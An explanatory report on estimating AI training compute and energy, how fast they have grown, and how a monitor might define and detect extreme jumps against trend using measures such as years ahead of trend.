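# Detecting Extreme Jumps in the Compute and Energy Used to Train AI

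## Compute, power and energy in a training run

To train a large AI model, computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model does well at some task, such as predicting text. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Frontier models, the largest of their time, now take 10^26 FLOP or more, and the figure has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The electric power that the largest training runs draw has roughly doubled each year. Detecting an extreme jump means recognizing, from inside or outside the industry, that one training run or one year has departed sharply from these trends.

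People who want such a monitor mostly want warning time. A regulator whose rules apply above a certain amount of compute would like to know that a model is coming before customers have it. Grid planners have a harder problem, because power lines and power stations take years to build, much longer than data centres. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). Its Memphis cluster accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak power demand, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. Safety researchers watch compute because capability has tended to follow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, along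 with compute. In the model, the two growth rates are proportional. If that is right, a jump in compute would be an early sign of a jump in ability, before anyone can test the finished model.

### What happens in a training run

A training run starts with a neural network whose parameters (adjustable numbers) are set to random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each next token. After each batch of text, the computers calculate how to change each parameter to make the predictions slightly better, and they all apply the same update before the next batch. The computers exchange data so often that developers prefer to put them in one building.

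Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which chips can do without constantly communicating with one another. EPRI notes that this stage may use different infrastructure from pretraining, which could make it easier to spread training over several sites.

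Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, including small trials, failed attempts and whole models they never release, as on final training runs. The usual definition of training compute leaves out these experiments, as well as inference, which is the use of the finished model to respond to users. Experiments, final runs and inference can all use the same kinds of chip, often in the same buildings. EPRI cites a projection that OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 would be $3 billion for training models, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Facebook divided its AI power capacity very differently in 2022, with 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference.

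### Two ways to count the compute

An observer can count the operations from the design of the model or from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which interpret the EU's AI Act. The first is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter performs per training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find the corrections takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token,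 and for those the formula should use the number of active parameters. The formula is also less accurate for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many tokens that never enter a training step.

The second method is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data, for memory and for each other, and EPRI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–40%. Compute estimates based on chip hours depend on the utilisation assumed. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 370,000 chip hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second). It assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40%, the same hours give 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

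A developer can use either method because it has the logs. Outsiders seldom know both the parameter count and the number of training tokens for a closed model, but the number of chips in a big cluster is hard to keep secret, so their estimates of the largest runs tend to rely on hardware data.

Which operations count toward a training run's compute is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission counts the compute a developer spends generating its own private training data, including samples it discards. It excludes failed experiments, evaluations, and the training of any larger model from which the developer distils a smaller one. It accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that switches to 8-bit training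 could therefore nearly double its FLOP, creating a jump in the trend, with the same chips and electricity.

### From chip-hours to gigawatt-hours

Electricity comes in through the time the chips spend working. Dividing training compute by what one chip achieves in an hour gives chip-hours, and then

energy = chip-hours × power per chip at the server × PUE

A server uses more power per chip than the chip's own rating. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 W, but an eight-chip server also contains other processors, memory and fans, and is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that real jobs draw about 80% of the server's rating, or roughly 1 kW per chip.

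Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. EPRI gives 1.1 to 1.3 for modern AI data centres. PUE cannot fall below 1, so an operator already at 1.1 can save at most 9% of its total power through better cooling. Improvised sites are less efficient, and Parshall assumes that cooling adds 60% to the computing equipment's power in small hidden clusters in ordinary buildings.

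This example assumes a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s, with 40% utilisation, 1 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2. Each chip achieves 989 × 0.4 ≈ 396 TFLOP/s, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the run takes about 350 million chip-hours. At 1.2 kWh per chip-hour, it uses 420 GWh. Finishing in 100 days requires about 146,000 chips, and the site draws about 175 MW throughout. The table changes one assumption at a time.

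| Assumption | Chip-hours (millions) | Energy (GWh) | Chips | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 350 | 420 | 146,000 | 175 |
| Utilisation 30% | 468 | 562 | 195,000 | 234 |
| PUE 1.1 | 350 | 386 | 146,000 | 161 |
| PUE 1.3 | 350 | 456 | 146,000 | 190 |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 176 | 211 | 73,000 | 88 |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 350 | 420 | 73,000 | 88 |

The 8-bit row is a best case, because utilisation may drop when the arithmetic gets faster. Even so, the last two rows show the risk of estimating compute from power draw. A developer could do the same training at half the power by changing the number format or by taking twice as long, and the power draw would be 88 MW in both cases.

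Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, similarly estimated the energy used to train a real model, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by 700 W, then by 2.03 to include the other hardware, by 0.75 because average power draw is about three quarters of peak, and by a PUE of 1.2. The result is 310 GWh, a quarter less than the 420 GWh in the worked example.

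The gap comes entirely from the chip-hours, which number 246 million in Epoch AI's estimate and 350 million in the one above. Epoch AI's energy use per chip-hour is actually slightly higher, at 1.28 kWh against 1.2. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 246 million H100-hours yield about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26 in that many chip-hours, xAI would have needed 57% utilisation, or some 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that its FLOP and GPU-hour figures both rest largely on xAI's public statements, "which are often vague". Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the chip-hours and the utilisation, while the conversion from chip-hours to energy is probably accurate to within 10 or 20%.

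Published power figures can also refer to capacity instead of actual draw. EPRI defines power demand as the peak demand of the data centre, including cooling, and estimates about 1,500 W per H100 for a large cluster. By that measure, the 146,000 chips in the example need a site of about 220 MW, although the run draws 175 MW on average. An observer who compares a capacity figure for one run with a meter reading for the next could therefore miss a real change of about a quarter of the load, or see one that didn't happen.

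### How the growth rates fit together

Energy is compute divided by efficiency, where efficiency means the FLOP that a facility gets from each joule of electricity. Average power is energy divided by the length of the run. Growth factors multiply and divide in the same way as the quantities themselves, so

power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × growth in run length)

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that efficiency doubles every two years, with the H100 reaching up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt. The facility in the worked example gets only about a quarter of that from its electricity because of poor utilisation and overheads. This does not change the growth rate as long as these losses continue to take the same share of the output.

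The 40% figure is uncertain. It is based on nine widely used chips and has a confidence interval of 30–60%, while a broader set of 47 chips gives 26%. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient on paper than its predecessor, the H100, which EPRI calculates as 27% a year. Efficiency also rises in steps, with each new generation of chips, so someone who assumes the wrong generation will misjudge a site's compute by a factor of about 1.6.

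With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency and run length each growing 1.4×, power grows about 2.6× a year. EPRI's example uses 4× for compute, 1.4× for efficiency and 1.26× for run length, which gives power growth of 2.27× a year.

Both results exceed the rate observers report for power, which "roughly doubled" each year. Part of the reason is that each growth rate comes from a different set of models, since developers disclose different things about different runs. Rising utilisation may also explain part of the gap. In Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018, utilisation grew about 1.1× a year among the 22 models with data, though the interval runs from no growth to 1.2×. Accounting for this lowers the 2.6× estimate to 2.3×. The discrepancy compounds over time. After three years, growth of 2× a year gives 8 times the power, while growth of 2.6× gives more than 17 times. A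 monitor that forecast power with the lower rate would therefore see an apparent twofold jump when nothing unusual had happened.

The identity holds by definition, regardless of what causes changes in its terms, so it doesn't imply that a more efficient chip will reduce power demand by the corresponding amount. EPRI acknowledges this about its own model, noting that a breakthrough in efficiency might lead companies to train with more compute on the same power, especially if power is what limits them. The same problem applies to run length, which is one of the factors that determine compute. If runs stop getting longer, companies may build bigger clusters or accept slower growth in compute.

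### How long a run can get

Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, based on Epoch AI's breakdown of that growth into more chips (1.69× a year), longer training (1.53×) and faster chips (1.41×). In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates that training time grew 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. GPT-4, Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama and Grok 3 reportedly each trained for 90 to 120 days.

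This can't go on for long, for a reason that Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a date by which the model must be ready. If it starts later it can buy better chips, and if it starts earlier the chips have longer to work. Let the compute that a dollar buys grow at a continuous rate g per year, and let the run last L years. Waiting a short time d improves the hardware by a fraction g × d, and uses up a fraction d ÷ L of the run. The two cancel when g = 1/L, so the best length is

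L = 1/g

Any longer run loses to one that starts later and finishes on the same day.

If only hardware improves, at g = 0.28, the limit is about 3.6 years. But algorithms also improve, and a developer usually fixes its training method at the start, so the growth rate of algorithmic progress (0.54 in the 2022 estimate) adds to g and lowers the limit to 1.2 years. If budgets are also rising and the developer has to buy all its chips at the outset, it has another reason to wait, and the limit falls to about six and a half months.

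Later estimates disagree mainly about that last step. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35× a year and algorithms 3×, which gives a limit of 8.6 months on run length. It leaves out budget growth because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips in the middle of a run, so rising budgets are no reason to delay. Parshall adds spending growth of 3.5× a year to the same formula and gets about 4.5 months. That is only a few weeks longer than the Grok 3 run, so runs should almost have stopped getting longer if his figures are right. If the trend continues, runs will reach Epoch AI's limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's approach seems closer to how the big developers work, since they bring clusters into service in phases. Neither calculation accounts for hardware failures or the pressure to release before a competitor,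 both of which favor shorter runs.

When run length stops growing, its factor in the identity becomes 1. Power must then grow 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6× a year for compute to keep growing 5× a year. If power growth stays at 2.6× instead, compute growth drops to about 3.6×. EPRI's forecast to 2030 assumes intermediate compute growth of 4.2× a year, with efficiency growing 33–52% and run length 10–20%. The resulting power growth is 2.6× a year, with a range of 2.2× to 2.9×. According to Epoch AI's summary of the same work, the largest single runs in 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 GW. The transition is awkward for a monitor because power growth could speed up noticeably some time around 2027 while compute growth stays the same.

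### Gigawatts and gigawatt-hours

Power is the rate at which a training run uses energy, and energy is the total used over the run. A utility needs the power figure to size a substation, while estimates of emissions and water use are based on energy. From its figure of 310 GWh for Grok 4, Epoch AI derives about 150,000 tons of CO2 and 750 million litres of water. Energy is also a closer guide to compute than power is, because with the same chips and utilisation, a given amount of energy produces the same number of FLOP however the developer schedules the run.

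A developer can therefore double its training compute without drawing more power, by running for twice as long. It can also double its power draw without using more compute, by finishing in 50 days a run that would have taken 100. The second case is plausible because, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, a developer that rents a small part of a large cloud has good reason to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips. An alarm based only on power would miss the longer run and go off for the shorter one.

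Power can be measured from the first day of a training run, whereas the total energy is known only when the run ends, which is late for a warning.

Both readings cover a whole site, though, which may not match a single training run. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, so the load of one run can appear on several meters. A run may also fill only part of a data centre, and when it finishes, the operator moves the chips to other work because they cost too much to leave idle. A site that draws 175 MW all year uses about 1,540 GWh, which is enough for three and a half runs like the one in the example, or for one such run and 265 days of replies to users.

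## What counts as an extreme jump

Training compute grows by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale suits it. Let y(t) be the base-10 logarithm of the largest training run up to date t. Steady growth is then a straight line,

y(t) = a + g × t

where g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and one OOM is a factor of ten. For fivefold yearly growth, g is 0.7, and Epoch AI (2026) gives the doubling time as 5.2 months. People use the word "jump" for at least four different departures from such a line, and each implies something different about the next training run.

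### Four departures from a straight line

In the strict sense, a jump is a single new value far above the line. If the earlier trend predicts ŷ for the date of the new run, then

size of jump = y − ŷ

A training run ten times larger than predicted is a jump of one order of magnitude (OOM). The definition does not specify what happens afterwards. Other developers may stay on the old trend, leaving the large run as an outlier, or growth may continue at the old rate from the higher level.

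A trend break is a lasting change in the slope. If growth changes from g₁ to g₂ at date T, then

y(t) = a + g₁ × t + (g₂ − g₁) × max(0, t − T)

The growth rate can change without any single value looking strange. If growth went from 5× to 10× a year, a run on the day of the change would be exactly on trend, but runs would be twice the predicted size one year later and eight times the predicted size three years later.

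The growth rate can also keep rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a log scale the line then bends upwards, with y″(t) > 0 for as long as this lasts. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, suggests that AI capabilities may grow like this, and uses the word "jolt" for an acceleration that itself increases. He takes the third derivative of capability C and divides it by C:

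J(t) = C‴(t) ÷ C(t)

Orban treats a sustained J > 0 as evidence of jolting, but he differentiates C rather than its logarithm, so steady exponential growth also passes his test. If C = e^(kt), J equals k³, which is positive for any positive growth rate. Compute growing at a steady 5× a year has k = 1.61 and J = 4.2, so it would always count as jolting. J would stay positive even if growth slowed steadily from 5× to 4× over a year.

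Orban accepts that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shorter doubling times, so a monitor should look at the doubling times directly. He also gives a dimensionless version of the third derivative, C‴C ÷ (C′C″). This ratio equals 1 for every exponential and exceeds 1 when the growth rate rises at a steady pace, so 1 is a better cut-off than 0. He has so far tested his detector only on simulated data, where it caught 95% of jolts with a 5% false-positive rate at low noise, and 85% with a 15% false-positive rate at high noise. Real compute records arrive only a few times a year, and calculating a third derivative amplifies any errors in them.

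Catching up after a pause is easy to mistake for a jump. During the pause, growth stops and y(t) falls below the trend line a + g × t. Afterwards, y(t) grows faster than g until it is back on the line. In AI, the worry is that chips would keep improving during a pause in development, leaving an "overhang" of unused capacity. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, suggests measuring overhang in OOM of training compute.

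History has few examples of rapid growth making up for progress lost to a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs for cases where outside events caused the pause. The closest is the land speed record, which did not change from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. The record then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend. A comment on the essay's LessWrong version adds the US Navy's tonnage between the world wars, though most other great powers' navies show no such pattern. AI may be a poor candidate for such catch-up growth, because AI companies buy so many of the chips that a pause would probably slow chip development too.

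### Years ahead of trend

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in 2020, AI Impacts scored historical advances by how many years early they came:

years ahead = progress since the last data point ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. A jump of more than 10 years counts as a discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more counts as a large discontinuity. For example, suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the invention is 95 years ahead.

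For exponential growth, the calculation uses logarithms:

years ahead = log₁₀(new value ÷ last value) ÷ g − years elapsed

Because of the subtraction, a jump that only returns compute to its trend scores zero. If the record stood for two years and a model then used 25 times as much compute, that model would be zero years ahead of a trend of fivefold growth per year. That is reasonable for a measure of technological surprise, but a 25-fold step would still shock anyone who had got used to the pause. A monitor should therefore also report the ratio to the previous record.

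The calculation depends on judgement. The researchers decided for each series whether growth was linear or exponential and when the current trend began. When growth seemed to speed up, they waited for the third point before treating it as a new trend, so the expected rate changed only after two surprises in a row. They called a discontinuity robust only if it clearly departed from a well-established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through scattered data.

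AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities worth more than ten years of earlier progress, which came from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a robust discontinuity worth more than a century of earlier progress. Large, robust discontinuities appeared in 32% of the trends and made up 1.4% of new data points in an average trend. But the researchers had gone looking for discontinuities, and they describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

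### The Great Eastern and the pyramids

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is one of the clearest outliers in the collection. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it 416 years ahead of the earlier trend in the Royal Navy's largest ships by tonnage, and 407 years ahead by displacement. It did not mark the start of faster growth, since more than forty years passed before another ship exceeded its length, gross tonnage or passenger capacity. The ship was a financial failure, and AI Impacts attributes its size to some combination of technical innovation and poor business decisions.

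The *Great Eastern*'s score depends heavily on the choice of metric and curve. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts it only about 40 years ahead of the trend in length. The navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a hyperbola fitted to their tonnage, the *Great Eastern* is 11 years ahead. No ship of any size could have scored higher at the time, because the hyperbola reaches infinite tonnage 11 years later.

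The Egyptian pyramids look more like a change in growth rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC and 62.5 m tall, about 9,000 years ahead of trend, and the 92 m Meidum pyramid, built some 40 years later, another 1,000 years ahead. Grace (2020), writing up the project for AI Impacts, treats the change in growth rate as the more basic event and Djoser as its first data point. The new rate lasted about a century. After that, nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for almost 4,000 years.

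On the day the Pyramid of Djoser was finished, an observer could not have told whether it was a one-off jump or a trend break. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a monitor should raise its estimate of future growth after a jump in compute, before it has the data to prove a trend break.

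### Compute on the same scale

Suppose that six months after the last record, a developer trains a model with ten times as much compute. At g = 0.7, tenfold growth takes 1.43 years, so the model is 0.93 years ahead of the trend. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth rate, which would put the model between 0.8 and 1.2 years ahead.

To be ten years ahead of the trend, a training run would have to exceed it by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about ten million. To be a century ahead, the factor would have to be about 10⁷⁰. The *Great Eastern* had a tonnage of 22,990, about six times the 3,759 of the largest Royal Navy ship of the line before it. That put it four centuries ahead of the trend in ship tonnage, but the same factor would put a training run only thirteen months ahead of the trend in compute.

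A training run can also fall below the trend. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model from about a year earlier, whereas on trend, compute doubles every five months.

Even an enormous national effort would not come near the ten-year mark. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine that the US government pools the country's AI chips and spends the same share of GDP on the project as Apollo did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. They estimate that it could complete a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run, 500 times the size of Grok 3's, by the end of 2027. That would be about two years earlier than projected by previous work, which assumed growth of 4× a year. The same run would be only about one year ahead if the trend were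 measured from Grok 3's release in early 2025 at 5× a year.

### Choosing a cut-off

A ten-year cut-off would therefore never flag a jump in compute. Fast trends need a different measure, and there are two sensible candidates.

One is the trend's own past variation. If earlier records typically missed the line by s OOM, then

surprise = (y − ŷ) ÷ s

The tenfold record in the example is 0.65 OOM above trend. If s is 0.2, that gap is more than three times the usual miss, and the record deserves attention. If s is 0.5, the gap is only 1.3 times the usual miss, and similar records will turn up regularly. However, s comes from a small number of records, and a heavy tail would make large misses more common than we would expect from s.

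An extreme jump can instead be defined by how fast institutions can respond. A commenter on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that almost any development looks continuous given enough hindsight and variables. The commenter proposes asking whether a change was discontinuous for decision-making by the large groups it affected. The *Great Eastern*'s 11-year figure, based on a hyperbolic trend, gives the objection some support.

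This can be made fairly exact. Suppose an institution needs R years to prepare for models of a certain size, and starts R years before the trend says they will arrive. If they arrive D years early, it is unprepared for D years or R years, whichever is shorter. A regulator that can act within a month is never caught out for longer than a month. Grid planners have much more to lose, because they need years, and a run that comes a year early leaves them a year short. Each institution can decide how long a gap it can tolerate and convert that into a multiple of the predicted value:

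| Years ahead | Compute, growing 5× a year | Power, growing 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| 1 | 5× | 2× |
| 2 | 25× | 4× |
| 10 | 9.8 million× | 1,024× |

The top row is too sensitive for most outside observers, whose estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 if they misjudge utilisation or number format. A monitor needs to consider both past variation and response time, because using only the first would raise alarms over trivial departures from a very smooth trend, and using only the second would raise them constantly when the trend is noisy. An extreme jump in compute is therefore a run that lies well outside the earlier scatter and comes early enough to leave some institution unprepared for too long. For many purposes, a reasonable starting threshold is a year ahead of trend, or five times the predicted compute.

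The baseline also needs to be chosen in advance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index of model capability than "the pre-Astra trend" predicted. A trend that included Astra might have predicted a higher score. Similarly, after every large compute record, analysts must decide whether to include it in the trend.

### Hard cases

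Suppose a developer splits a run in two. It trains a model with five times the record compute, releases it after six months, then uses the same amount of compute again to train the model further and releases the result six months later. The first release is 0.5 years ahead of trend. The second has twice the compute of the first, which puts it slightly behind trend for its date. Neither looks remarkable alone, but as long as g is fixed, successive scores add up. The total is 0.43 years, the same score a single tenfold run would have received on the later date. A split therefore doesn't hide the jump from a monitor that counts all the compute that went into one model and adds up the scores over, say, a year. If the developer trains two separate models instead, there is no tenfold jump in training compute, though electricity use may look as if there were one. If it trains a very large model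 only to distil a smaller one from it and never releases the large one, the usual definition excludes the large model, but a monitor meant to give warning should count it.

A newcomer has no trend of its own, and AI Impacts does not score a value with fewer than two earlier ones. A newcomer's training run should therefore be scored against the frontier, using earlier records set by any developer. The *Great Eastern* was also a newcomer, a civilian ship compared with a series of warships. AI Impacts could still score it because the world's largest ship is always at least as large as the largest warship, and because the record-holder three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. For compute, the equivalent check is whether the dataset is missing earlier large runs. If it is, a newcomer's record will look more sudden than it was.

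A single developer can also jump while the frontier does not. Suppose a company's largest training run had been growing fivefold a year, then went from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in one year. The company would be 1.4 years ahead of its own trend, but if a competitor had already trained a model with more compute, the overall record would not change. The jump would matter little to a grid planner or a safety regulator watching the most capable models, but it may be the most important jump of the year for a government that wants to know whether a rival has obtained chips it was not supposed to have. Monitors should track both the overall record and each developer's largest run, and say which one an alarm refers to.

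### Whether to expect large jumps

Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity and 13 might have, and he called 12 of these big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. Assuming that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' tests, he estimated a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust discontinuity and, if it does, about a 1% chance that it happens in a given year. He raised these estimates to 30% and 2% for AI, though he says he did not do this "in a principled way". His sample is better than AI Impacts', but he judged discontinuities more loosely, mostly by reading each technology's Wikipedia article.

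These base rates provide little direct evidence about compute, because they mostly come from slow trends, in which a jump by a modest factor equals decades of progress at the earlier rate. The types of trend that jumped are more informative. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of its performance, which are closer to the product's purpose. The 16 features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the six performance measures averaged 0.3. Training compute resembles a ship's size because it is a means to an end. Developers buy it to get a capable model, so it could jump more readily than capability does.

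Spending is the main way this could happen. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years of progress ahead of earlier explosives in energy per unit of weight, and the Manhattan Project, which built them, took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant recalls that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities came from sudden investment. Another does not dispute this but wants to separate such cases from technological surprises, because an observer can model the investment. The participants also disagree about GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of four months earlier. It looked like a jump in size, but its ability to predict text followed a known scaling law. The distinction between investment and technological surprise matters little for a compute monitor, because it is supposed to detect jumps in spending.

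The case against very large jumps is that spending can no longer exceed the trend by as much as it once could. Another comment in the same discussion estimates that a secret Manhattan Project for AI would have cost about $1 trillion when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. That gap of four orders of magnitude would have equalled slightly under four years of growth at the rate of the time. Berg and Ho find that Apollo-scale spending is already in line with the trend in what US companies pay Nvidia for AI hardware. Construction time also limits jumps. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a very large data centre typically takes one to three years to build, so most of a jump's hardware has to exist, or be under construction, well before the run begins.

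The quickest route is to put existing chips under one organisation, which a government could do without waiting for new buildings. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five, which is about one year's growth.

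## How training compute and power have grown

The years-ahead score and the fivefold cut-off both depend on a growth rate, and published rates for training compute range from about 3× to almost 10× a year. Nearly all come from a single database, maintained by Epoch AI. The rates differ because analysts select different models, start at different dates and treat outliers differently.

### One database, several growth rates

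Epoch AI calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, has more than 1,000 citations, has many users or is historically important. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each group, analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
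|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× |
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

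The top row is based on 428 models. Epoch AI summarises the growth in their training compute as 4.4× a year, although its regression gives 4.7×. A model's date explains 60% of the variation in log compute, and the rest is scatter among models of similar age. The interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope, so a monitor cannot use it to judge how far a single new model might fall from the line.

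The 9.5× row shows how the choice of sample can distort an estimate of growth. Language models started small and grew quickly until they caught up with the largest game-playing and vision models around 2020. Epoch AI finds that growth in the ten largest language models then slowed to about 5× a year. Someone who tracked only language models in 2019 would have seen much faster growth than at the overall frontier, which was moving at its usual pace. Growth rates for single companies are less certain. The same analysis gives 5× a year for OpenAI's largest models (interval 3× to 10×) and 7× for Meta's (interval 5× to 10×).

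Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year, with a total rise of about 10,000-fold among the five largest models. At that rate, a 10,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years. If the period starts in January 2020, it ends around September 2025, so the trend may include little or no data from 2026.

Power has grown more slowly than compute. EPRI finds that it grew 2.1× a year over 15 years for the ten largest models at each date (90% interval: 2.0× to 2.3×), and 2.2× a year for the five largest between 2018 and 2025. These figures cover only models whose developers disclosed their hardware, and they describe peak capacity. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the rest of the server, and by a PUE that falls to 1.08 in 2025. For the 100,000 H100s used to train Grok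 3, this gives 138 MW, close to the 150 MW that EPRI lists for the site. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW two years earlier.

*Data on AI Models* reports that over the last ten years, hardware became 12 times as efficient, shorter number formats brought an eightfold gain, and training runs became four times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed for a given amount of training compute by a factor of 384, or about 1.8× a year. Dividing the 4× annual growth in compute by 1.8 gives power growth of 2.2× a year, in line with the measured rate. Shorter number formats contribute about 1.2× a year, which may explain part of the gap between the 2.6× calculated earlier and the rate observers report. Developers cannot keep shortening number formats indefinitely, so power may grow faster relative to compute once these savings run out.

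### What became of earlier estimates

OpenAI published an influential early estimate, *AI and Compute*, in 2018. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 11× a year, and over 300,000-fold in total. Their series ran from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

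The estimate for the last point, AlphaGo Zero, is now much lower. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still put AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times any earlier model. Epoch AI's later table puts them at 6.5 × 10²⁰ and 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least 150 times lower. On those figures, the largest run of the period was GNMT, a Google translation system from 2016, which used about 14,000 times the compute of AlexNet. Spread over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, that increase is 6.6× a year.

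A change in what counts as training could explain most of the revision, because the two programs spent most of their compute on simulated games that generated training data. The European Commission's guidelines would count the compute used for those games. The revision also changed when the jump occurs. In the older data, AlphaGo set the record by a wide margin in 2017, and nothing passed it for more than two years. In the newer data, the record hardly changes from 2016 until autumn 2019, then rises fivefold in six weeks.

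*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, another 2022 paper led by Sevilla, used more data. It found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. It also proposed a separate "large-scale era" from late 2015, in which big companies trained models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Compute for these models doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

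The six-month doubling has held up well. By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and still found that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4× a year. The evidence for a separate large-scale era looks weaker. The era's boundaries came from a definition that was more sensitive to outliers. When Epoch AI switched to the ten largest models at each date, it found a single frontier that grew quickly and then slowed around 2018. A line with a break fitted the frontier data better than a straight line in all 1,000 resamplings, but the date of the break is uncertain, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. The estimated growth rate after the break is 4.2× a year without the two AlphaGo programs and 3.3× with them at their old values.

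Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers in the early 2010s used far less compute than they could have. They could scale up training quickly on small clusters until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, when they needed dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, the fast growth before 2018 was catching up, and it is a poor guide to how fast frontier training compute can grow now.

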